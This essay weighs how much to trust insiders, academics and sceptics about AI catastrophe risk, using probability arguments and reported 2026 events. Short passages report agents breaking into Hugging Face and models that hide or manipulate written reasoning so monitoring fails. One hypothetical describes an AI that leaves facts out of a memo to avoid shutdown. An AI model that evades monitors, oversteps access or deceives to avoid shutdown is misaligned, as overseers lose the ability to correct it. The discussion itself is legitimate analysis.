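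Suppose a company has trained a model in private, and its staff test whether it is dangerous. The test shows danger 90 per cent of the time if the model is dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it is safe. An employee who simply repeats the result tells outsiders something they could not have worked out themselves. A warning from that employee is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, and the reverse is true of a reassurance.

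Suppose an employee owns shares, has not seen the test results, and would call the model safe whether or not it is. The employee's statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no evidence about whether the model is safe.

Many employees know a lot about their company's models and also own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to reassure the public. Suppose that 90 per cent of employees see a bad test result if a model is dangerous, and 10 per cent do if it is safe. Suppose also that four out of five of those who see a bad result call the model safe anyway, while everyone who sees a good result reports it truthfully. Then 98 per cent of employees will call the model safe if it is safe, and 82 per cent will if it is dangerous. A reassurance is therefore almost no evidence of safety, favouring it by only 1.2 to 1. Warnings become rare, since 18 per cent of employees give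 one if the model is dangerous and 2 per cent if it is safe, but each warning still favours danger by 9 to 1, as it would if every employee were truthful.

Pressure to warn would have the opposite effect, and employees can face pressure in either direction, depending on the claim. Investors like to hear that a company's models will soon do the work of its researchers, but they are less keen to hear that nobody will be able to control the result. Someone who says that AI is becoming dangerously powerful makes both claims, and the claim about power may be good for business even if the claim about danger isn't.

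### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, compared people inside and outside the leading AI companies. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at a leading company, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

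Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself. They differed more on how close this automation was. Most company researchers thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field, partly because even people can't tell in advance which ideas will. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Those who were not very worried were mostly academics.

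Company researchers may simply have seen more of AI's progress. A former employee of one company said that people there remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, as well as the arguments that it would soon stall, all of which turned out to be false. This experience gave them feedback on the speed of progress, but not on whether anyone can control the result.

The two groups also work among people who reward different opinions. All the company researchers said that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their employers encouraged this. One student said that a person who raises the subject in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Colleagues' approval may therefore shape academics' doubts as much as it shapes company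 researchers' confidence. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies gain from promising investors too much.

The four former employees might have helped to separate the effects of knowledge from those of incentives, since they had worked inside a company but no longer drew a salary there. They had mixed views on how clear the path was. But there are only four of them, they may still own shares, and their doubts could be a reason they left.

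The study is better evidence of why people hold their views than of how many hold them. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and a programme that trains AI safety researchers paid for the work. Field and colleagues used Claude, which is made by one of the companies under discussion, to sort the participants' positions for the study's charts.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. (The abstract gives a higher figure of 17 out of 25 for those who expected more models to stay internal.) If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders will have to rely more and more on employees' word.

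### July to September 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day and more than 1,200 the next. The signatories saw a real risk that AI would improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked for tools to slow development but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

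Some signatories knew from their daily work how much AI research AI was already doing. Anthropic had made part of this public in June, when it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Other signatories were recruiters and salespeople, who had probably seen little more of the unreleased models than the public had.

Signing was also safer than it looked, because an employee risks very little by signing alongside their chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously, so some seem to have expected trouble.

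The companies also stood to gain from a slowdown that bound everyone. It would remove each company's fear that slowing down alone would let a rival overtake it, and it might keep the leading companies ahead.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count suggesting that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may have seen more to worry them, but the company also attracts people who are already worried, and its leaders approve of voicing such worries.

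Mowshowitz strongly supports the statement and thinks its wording is deliberately vague, so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares complained about this vagueness, writing that if engineers disagreed about how likely a bridge was to collapse, they would not open a joint statement by saying that it could make commutes much better. As with the pause letter of 2023, the signatures are evidence of concern about speed, but they are little evidence of how likely the signatories think extinction is.

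Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed too. On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "internal results" led him to expect progress to continue at this speed until AI drives its own development. He also disclosed that one of OpenAI's main safety tools, monitoring the reasoning that its models write out as they work, was becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing anything down, and they are getting better at manipulating what they write.

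The essay did not include the internal results, so outsiders could not check them. OpenAI did publish some related figures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments in mid-August. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

Parts of Pachocki's essay served his employer, OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He called Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor and argued that the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. Self-interest explains other parts less well. He admitted that a tool on which OpenAI had staked a lot was weakening, and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These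 admissions deserve more weight than the praise for Astra. But OpenAI had not stopped scaling, and had begun training a more powerful model on 28 August.

Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful.

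Coxon's inside information was mainly about people. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared what competition would lead it to do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not call either company's safety work fake. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he reported that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. Outsiders can't hear those conversations, so his report is useful evidence of what the people building AI believe, though only indirect evidence of whether they are right.

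Speaking out also cost Coxon money. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own their shares, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four. The company was then preparing a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could in theory have profited from a scandal that damaged only Anthropic, but he criticised both companies and said he was leaving the industry. His post drew more than 115 million views, but he could hardly have counted on that. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had said much the same before.

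Two colleagues who kept their jobs then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the estimate that Marcus objected to, of more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Few people are better placed to know whether Anthropic has such a plan, but working there helps much less with the 10 per cent estimate, which is a forecast about machines that nobody has built.

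Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He also said that more senior employees worry more. This may be because they see more test results. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they were worried before their company had any models to test.

Hubinger and Marks took some risk by saying that Anthropic, their employer, lacks a plan, which is awkward for a company about to sell shares. But Anthropic has built its reputation on taking the danger of AI seriously, and the more dangerous AI seems, the more important Hubinger's and Marks's teams become.

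Paul Christiano also spoke out that week, as he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control* summarises his view that the company was not on course to make the risk acceptable. He gained nothing obvious by criticising the organisation he was joining. He had already put the risk at 50 per cent, so his warning was unsurprising except in its timescale. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term". Christiano had long expected AI to advance gradually, so this was a change of mind, which makes it more informative than a repeat of his old estimate.

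Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares then fell. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

Outside investigators can check some of what companies and their staff say about unreleased models. Nolan reports that one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident and published their findings, so the public did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

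### What each camp says about the other's motives

Sceptics often say that companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful, or to get rules that hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for example by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Anthropic replied that it had supported a Californian safety law whose main duties apply to Anthropic but not to start-ups, because they cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

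Alex Bores, a New York politician who wants stricter rules, makes nearly the opposite charge. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the reverse. He cites OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company could want one rule and oppose another, so Sacks and Bores may both be partly right. But a company gives up little by issuing a public warning if its lobbyists are fighting the rules that the warning would justify.

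September's fall in share prices counts against the idea that alarm is simply good marketing. Investors seem to have feared that the calls for a slowdown might lead to one. Vague talk about dangerously powerful AI may still help sales, because it doesn't commit anyone to selling less.

The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many company researchers off the record, told Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that her editors almost always ask whether claims about AI are just marketing. She consults people with different interests, including academics, independent experts and both political parties, and takes a risk more seriously when they agree. This works only if they have looked into the matter separately rather than relied on the same source. Sun's examples of agreement are risks from cyberattacks and biology, but these groups do not agree about extinction.

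Safety researchers face a similar charge, because their jobs exist only as long as people think the risk is real. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities both build the community and produce its knowledge, and that these two processes strengthen each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights their findings about close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which could lead members to think alike.

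A student might read about AI risk on a forum, ask a career adviser there what to do, win an essay prize and then get a grant. At every step, the people who judge the student already believe that the risk is serious. A student who concludes that it is small will probably leave, and the community will lose a critic even though nobody has lied or silenced anyone.

Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, was funding AI advisers in congressional offices through another organisation, Horizon. Critics feared that the advisers would draw attention away from present harms and towards rules that suited leading AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy's network. Horizon replied that its fellowships do not serve particular policy goals.

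Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave a prize to an essay arguing that AI systems have less than a 1 per cent chance of becoming deceptive in the way many safety researchers fear. A contest can't undo the effect of years of grants, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that the foundation only pays people who warn about AI risk. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a more lasting remedy, that safety researchers publish their materials so outsiders can challenge them.

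Another reply is that people who wanted money would build AI rather than warn about it. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could reach 2.5 per cent of the American economy in 2027, far more than anyone spends on safety. This reply was stronger when most safety researchers worked at small non-profits, but many now work for AI companies and own the same kind of shares as the colleagues they worry about.

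Proponents say that salaries and shares give people a financial reason to be reassuring. Coxon's account of executives who sound calmer in the press than in private supports this, although those executives are worried, not sceptical. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Huang sells the chips that AI developers need, so both would lose a lot from a long slowdown. That is a reason to give their confidence little weight, but it doesn't apply to sceptics such as Mitchell and Narayanan, who work at research institutions. Their peers may still reward them for doubting, as academics described in interviews with Field and colleagues.

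Warning about AI risk also lowers people's status in parts of Silicon Valley. Sun says that "doomer" has become an insult there for people who supposedly would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution, and that this keeps impressionable young people out of safety work. An engineer among start-up founders may therefore lose friends for voicing concerns that people at an effective altruism conference would respect.

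Some sceptics argue that nobody who expected AI to kill everyone would help to build it. Sun found that some researchers stay because they hope for great benefits, some because they think the technology will arrive whatever they do, and some because they want to secure their own future before AI takes most jobs. Marks says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Staying in a well-paid job is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks the work is safe.

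### Statements against one's own interest

A warning from an employee who loses money by giving it counts for more than one from a campaigner, because people seldom say things that harm themselves unless they believe them. American courts apply the same reasoning. They normally exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said, but they make an exception for some statements that harmed the speaker, such as an acknowledgement of a debt.

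Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later withdrew the threat and he kept the shares, but his refusal still supports his credibility because he expected to lose them at the time.

Usually it's harder to tell what a speaker's interest is. While LeCun worked for Meta, he argued that large language models would not lead to human-level AI, even as Meta spent billions on them. He now runs a company that is developing an alternative, so the same claim helps him attract investors. This doesn't change the quality of the argument, but the fact that he makes it is now weaker evidence. Company warnings can be just as ambiguous. Firms that sell shares to the public have to disclose the risks to their business and can be sued for leaving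 out a known danger, so a frightening paragraph in a prospectus may be there to protect the company.

Approval from friends can also make up for what a speaker loses by speaking out. In the example of the privately tested model, suppose one in ten of the employees who saw a good result now warn the public anyway, because the people they admire would think well of them. Then 19 per cent of employees would warn if the model was dangerous, and 11 per cent would if it was safe. The likelihood ratio of a warning would fall from 9 to 1.7, though most employees would still be under pressure to reassure. Even a modest reward for alarm has this large an effect because nearly all the employees who test a safe model see a good result, so a small share of them produces many false warnings.

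Sceptical claims also deserve extra weight when they go against the speaker's interests. A safety researcher who says the danger is smaller than colleagues think may lose grants and friends. Garfinkel, for example, voiced his doubts about the classic arguments for AI risk on a podcast made by people who recommend careers in AI safety.

Even a large sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, OpenAI's chief scientist was still writing about it as a future event.

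## How far a speaker's background should change a belief

Outsiders who can't inspect the models still have to decide how far to believe people who may be sincere but mistaken. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a novice has good reason to trust one of two quarrelling experts more than the other, and listed five kinds of evidence that could help. All five exist for AI risk, but each has gaps:

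| Kind of evidence | What a novice can find on AI risk |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Plenty of books and debates, but many premises are technical |
| Agreement from other experts | Several surveys, which show divided opinion |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Prizes and posts, mostly for building or studying AI and not for predicting its dangers |
| Interests and biases | Easy to find, on both sides |
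| Track records | A few years of forecasts about AI progress |

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of the five. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Forecasts of AI progress can also be checked later, but nobody could ever confirm a forecast of human extinction.

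A novice who checks a speaker's record may also have to judge the speaker's arguments. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly discusses Yudkowsky's early expectation of a fast take-off, meaning a sudden jump to AI far beyond human ability. Its author thinks great confidence in this would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because supporters of the idea had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. But readers then convinced the author that another of Yudkowsky's arguments had a more favourable interpretation.

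Much of what experts say is "esoteric" in Goldman's sense, meaning a novice can't tell whether it is true. But if one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some evidence that the first knows more. Von Wendt made this kind of judgement when complaining that LeCun and Mitchell seemed not to know the orthogonality thesis. Such judgements are easy to get wrong, because a practised debater can look better informed than a hesitant specialist.

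*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically, that judging the reliability of conflicting experts won't dependably give a novice a better-founded opinion. That may be true if the novice wants to decide which expert is right. Working out roughly how far to change a belief is a smaller task, and simple arithmetic helps with it.

### One informed person

Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose informed people voice concern about AI 60 per cent of the time if the risk is serious and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 60/40, or 1.5, so hearing one such person voice concern multiplies a listener's odds that the risk is serious by 1.5. A listener who started at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, would move to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. One who started at 5 per cent would move to about 7 per cent, and one who started at 0.1 per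 cent would move to 0.15 per cent.

An informed person who is not concerned has the opposite effect. Such people make up 40 per cent of the informed if the risk is serious and 60 per cent if it isn't, so the ratio is 2/3, and a listener who starts at 50 per cent drops to 40. After hearing one person of each kind, the listener is back at 50.

A speaker's knowledge widens the gap between how often they would make a claim if it were true and how often they would make it if it were false. If training made people right nine times in ten, those rates would be 90 and 10 per cent, and hearing one speaker make the claim would raise a listener's belief in it from 50 to 90 per cent. Incentives to make the claim whether or not it is true narrow the gap.

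The ratio also depends on the claim, even for the same speaker. An engineer's opinion might warrant a ratio of 5 on whether developers can build very capable systems soon, but barely above 1 on whether anyone could correct a superintelligence. Even strong evidence about one premise can be weak evidence about the conclusion. With Carlsmith's numbers, a ratio of 5 on the premise about capability becomes a ratio of only about 1.4 on catastrophe.

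### A hundred informed people

Multiplying the odds that the risk is serious by 1.5 for each informed person who voices concern is correct only if their opinions are independent once the facts are fixed, so that one person's mistake doesn't make the next person more likely to make it. If a hundred people voiced concern, this method would turn even odds into about 400 million billion to 1, which is absurd.

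Goldman's example of the opposite is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. Goldman proves that the same holds for a less devoted follower. If B repeats A's opinion 80 per cent of the time, whether A is right or wrong, B's agreement has a ratio of 80/80, or 1, and so adds no evidence.

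B's agreement adds evidence only if B is less likely to agree with A when A is wrong than when A is right. Suppose B reads A's reasons critically and agrees 70 per cent of the time when A is right and 50 per cent of the time when A is wrong. B's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Multiplying this by A's ratio of 1.5 gives 2.1, which moves the listener from 50 to 68 per cent.

Experts who have never met may still hold related opinions, because they often learned from the same sources. Many members of the AI safety community have read Yudkowsky's essays, and many machine learning researchers learned from the same few textbooks. A small group's opinion can therefore be stronger evidence than a larger group's if its members formed their views more independently. Goldman would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because he thinks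 creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

A formula from statistics shows how much dependence can cost. If n people make estimates, and every pair of estimates has the same correlation r, the group carries as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3:

| People who give an estimate | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 |
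|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

A group of any size counts as at most 1/r independent people. Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If the hundred worried people count as 3.3, their combined ratio is nearly 4, which moves the listener from 50 to 79 per cent.

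The formula fits opinions about AI only roughly. It applies to the average of equally accurate numerical estimates, whereas people either voice concern or don't. A standard model for yes-or-no answers (the beta-binomial) gives a hundred unanimous people with the same correlation a ratio of about 10, which would move the listener to 91 per cent. More importantly, r has to be the correlation between people's errors. People may also agree because they have all recognised the truth, and counting them doesn't show whether they agree for that reason or because they share the same errors. The value of 0.3 is a guess, since nobody has measured this correlation for AI researchers.

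Informed people are also far from unanimous. Suppose 60 of the hundred are concerned and 40 are not. If they were independent, the ratio would be over 3,000. With a correlation of 0.3, it is only 1.2 or 1.3, depending on the method, and the listener ends up at about 55 to 57 per cent. A single worried person moved the listener further than that. The split is very weak evidence because people who share their errors could easily divide 60 to 40 whether or not the risk was serious.

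Agreement is much stronger evidence when it comes from a variety of groups. Ten unrelated groups of ten people, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, provide as much evidence as 27 independent people, eight times as much as one group of a hundred. A worried engineer, an economist and a biologist who reached their views separately should therefore move a listener more than three safety researchers from the same fellowship.

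When people choose a field because of opinions they already hold, those opinions may provide no evidence about the risk. People chose their jobs this way in the invented safety field where 77 per cent were worried. If equally many people hold those opinions whether or not the risk is serious, the field will look the same in both cases, and a worried member's likelihood ratio will be exactly 1.

Selection weakens the evidence less when people learn about the subject before they choose whether to join a group. Suppose again that 60 per cent of informed people are concerned if the risk is serious and 40 per cent if it isn't, and that three in ten of the concerned people join, compared with one in ten of the others. Then 82 per cent of members will be concerned if the risk is serious and 67 per cent if it isn't, so a member's concern has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5. A member who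 changes sides after joining deserves more attention, because selection into the group can't explain the change.

### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

When a speaker gives reasons for an opinion, the listener can check those reasons directly. Suppose a garden sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put the chance at 90 per cent, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate. In probability theory, the sprinkler is said to "screen off" the night from the pavement.

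Yudkowsky argues that true claims tend to have good arguments for them, which experts hear and find convincing. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, but someone who already knows the argument and can judge it learns little more from the expert's belief. For example, almost anyone can follow Vael Gates's argument about an imaginary AI that leaves alarming facts out of its memo so that people won't shut it down, so the argument is equally strong whether Hinton or a student makes it.

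Much of the case about AI risk isn't like that. A listener may agree that an AI with a fixed goal would resist being switched off, but have no idea whether training produces AI with fixed goals. On that point the speaker's background still counts. Experienced people are also more likely to know of evidence against what they are saying, and they may rely on a sense of what usually works that they can't put into words. Koçak and colleagues point out that people's stated reasons may not be the ones that led them to their opinion. If they aren't, checking the stated argument leaves out part of the speaker's evidence. A good speaker can also persuade a novice with a bad argument, which may be part of what happened at the Harvard event.

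Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can do entirely without authority. If he and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on probability theory, made the same statement about probability, he would want people to trust Jaynes's slightly more. But he also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, which he could show with algebra alone. For AI risk, this suggests relying on a speaker's background only for the parts of an argument one can't check.

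### Attacking the speaker

Attacking a person is a fallacy when it replaces an answer to the person's argument. Yudkowsky has no formal training in machine learning and LeCun has a company to promote, but neither fact shows a flaw in their reasoning. Those facts are fair to mention when either man asks people to take his word for something, because they affect how likely he would be to say it if it were false.

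A speaker's interests can make a large difference to what they conclude. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A patient relying on a company's report would want to know this. But the gap doesn't show that any particular drug is useless, and part of it could exist because companies chose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs.

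Battersby, who writes about when to trust a source, suggests asking whether a claim comes from a reliable field of knowledge, whether the relevant experts agree on it, and whether evidence supports it. None of these questions concerns the speaker's manners or friends. Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and it is doubtful that predicting the behaviour of superintelligence is a reliable field. By this standard, a claim that either sceptics or proponents make without evidence deserves little weight.

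Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, suggests that listeners often face questions where every expert may have an interest in the answer. He also points out that having no good reason to trust someone is different from having a good reason to distrust them. A novice who knows nothing about a safety researcher's motives should be cautious, but has no grounds for assuming that the researcher is exaggerating.

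### Explaining a belief away

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Rejecting the structure because it came from a daydream would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief false because of its origin. Chemists have since confirmed the ring by other means.

A debunking argument also starts from a belief's origins, but it concludes only that the belief is unfounded, and an unfounded belief could still be true. The debunker has to show that something other than the facts explains the belief and would have produced it even if it were false, and that the believer has no other good support for it.

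The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation thought there was an important difference between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of how the world is. Most of those who trained at Harvard rejected the distinction. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. He thought the students in each place had found their own teachers' reasons especially persuasive. The distinction may well be real, but the near-unanimity of Oxford philosophers is poor evidence for it. The gap that Grace's team found between AI researchers with first degrees from Asia and other AI researchers raises a similar suspicion.

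It is easy to tell a debunking story about either camp on AI risk:

| Belief | What might produce it even if it were false | People whom the story fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Science fiction has prepared people to expect extreme outcomes | Bengio, who played the danger down for years and changed his mind after ChatGPT |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Jobs, grants and friends in the safety community | Hinton, who was already famous and gave up a job at Google |
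| Fears of catastrophe are overblown | Researchers can't bear to think that their life's work might do harm | Superforecasters, most of whom have never built AI |
| Fears of catastrophe are overblown | Salaries, shares and companies to promote | Mitchell and Narayanan, who work at research institutions |

Each of these explanations probably accounts for some people's views, but none accounts for a whole camp. People who offer them also tend to stop too early, once they have shown that the cause exists. Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning is evidence that wishful thinking delayed his alarm. It doesn't establish that LeCun is calm for the same reason, or that he would still be calm if the evidence of danger were overwhelming.

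Debunking opinions by pointing to their causes can also discredit too many of them. Goldman discusses a theory, which some readers find in the work of the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists and in no way reflect nature. If this were true, no scientist's opinion would be evidence of anything. A listener who explains away everyone's opinion about AI is left with their own initial opinion, which also has causes, such as the films they have seen and the friends they have.

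### When equals disagree

Experts face a further problem when someone equally capable disagrees with them. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates shares of $43 and another calculates $45. When they have disagreed before, they have been right equally often, and neither is tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. He also thinks that if two weather forecasters with equal records study the same data and give 55 and 45 per cent chances of rain, they should move their estimates towards each other.

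Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, calls views like this "conciliatory". In one argument for them, Elga describes two friends who judge a long series of horse races. If one friend is 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagree, then after enough disagreements that friend will be almost certain of being the better judge, without having learned the result of any race. That is absurd, so Elga concludes that neither friend should favour their own judgement.

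Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly may reasonably keep their view when others disagree, because the evidence itself should determine what they believe. In one of Kelly's examples, one person correctly judges from the evidence that a claim is 20 per cent likely, while an equally able person misreads the same evidence and says 80. If both move to 50, the quality of the evidence no longer affects what they believe.

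Kelly has since softened his position and now accepts that a mathematician with a sound proof should become less sure of it if several good colleagues independently reject it, though the proof still counts for a lot.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if people start from the same probabilities, update them by the rules of probability and have common knowledge of each other's opinions, those opinions can't differ. Kelly replies that assuming the same starting probabilities amounts to assuming that people already agree on what any piece of evidence would mean. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate didn't agree on that, so their failure to converge doesn't prove that either group was irrational.

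Even if the groups had wanted to meet halfway, they would have had to agree on where that was. The concerned group's median was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, which average to about 10 per cent. The sceptics could object that this would multiply their estimate by more than 80 while only halving the other side's. If both sides instead changed their odds by the same factor, they would meet at 1.7 per cent. Christensen's restaurant bill doesn't raise this problem, because $43 and $45 are so close together.

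Deciding who counts as an equal is harder still, and King, in *Disagreement*, asks how often the people who disagree with us really are our equals. Kelly counts two people as peers on a question if they know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Each side can use this definition to exclude much of the other. A proponent can say that many sceptics aren't peers because most of the experts in Field's survey hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", and a sceptic can say the same of many proponents because they have never kept a real system running.

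Elga asks whether, leaving aside your reasoning about the disputed question, you would expect the other person to be right as often as you when you disagree. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about the related questions of whether people have souls and what rights people have. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either, and she need not move halfway toward Beth's view.

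The dispute about AI risk is similarly connected to other disputes. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides differ in how they understand intelligence and control as well as in their forecasts. A proponent who thinks LeCun is wrong about intelligence has a reason to discount his opinion about extinction, and LeCun can discount the proponent's opinion for the same reason.

Elga says everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, rather than listen only to people they already agree with. He adds that his rule demands far more deference than most people show. He also thinks the rule gives no advice in some deep disagreements, because once people set aside everything in dispute, they have nothing left by which to judge each other. The camps on AI risk probably agree on enough, including much about present systems, that each should give the other's opinion some weight.

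Conciliatory views also run into trouble when people apply them to the debate over conciliation itself. Christensen defends conciliation and Kelly opposes it, and the two seem about equally well qualified, so anyone who agrees with Christensen should apparently move halfway towards Kelly's view. Elga avoids this problem by making an exception for the subject of disagreement, though he would still have people give ground on many other subjects.

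The philosophers' dispute matters less to a layperson than it seems. Even Kelly thinks 50 per cent is a reasonable answer for someone who knows only that one good judge says 20 and an equally good judge says 80. The layperson's difficulty is finding out whether the judges are equally good.

### Acting on a small probability

A person can suspend judgement about AI risk, but doing nothing about it is still a policy choice for a government. In its discussion of disagreement, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a dispute about action still requires a choice about what to do.

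In another of Christensen's examples, a colleague's opinion changes a decision without settling who is right. Two theories might explain a patient's dangerous symptoms, and they call for different treatments. One doctor is 65 per cent confident in theory A, and an equally good colleague is 35 per cent confident in it. The treatment for A is excruciating, but a doctor who is 65 per cent confident in A should prescribe it, because it offers the better chance of saving the patient's life. If the colleague's view lowers the doctor's confidence to about 50 per cent, the two treatments seem about equally likely to work, and the pain is a good reason to choose the other treatment.

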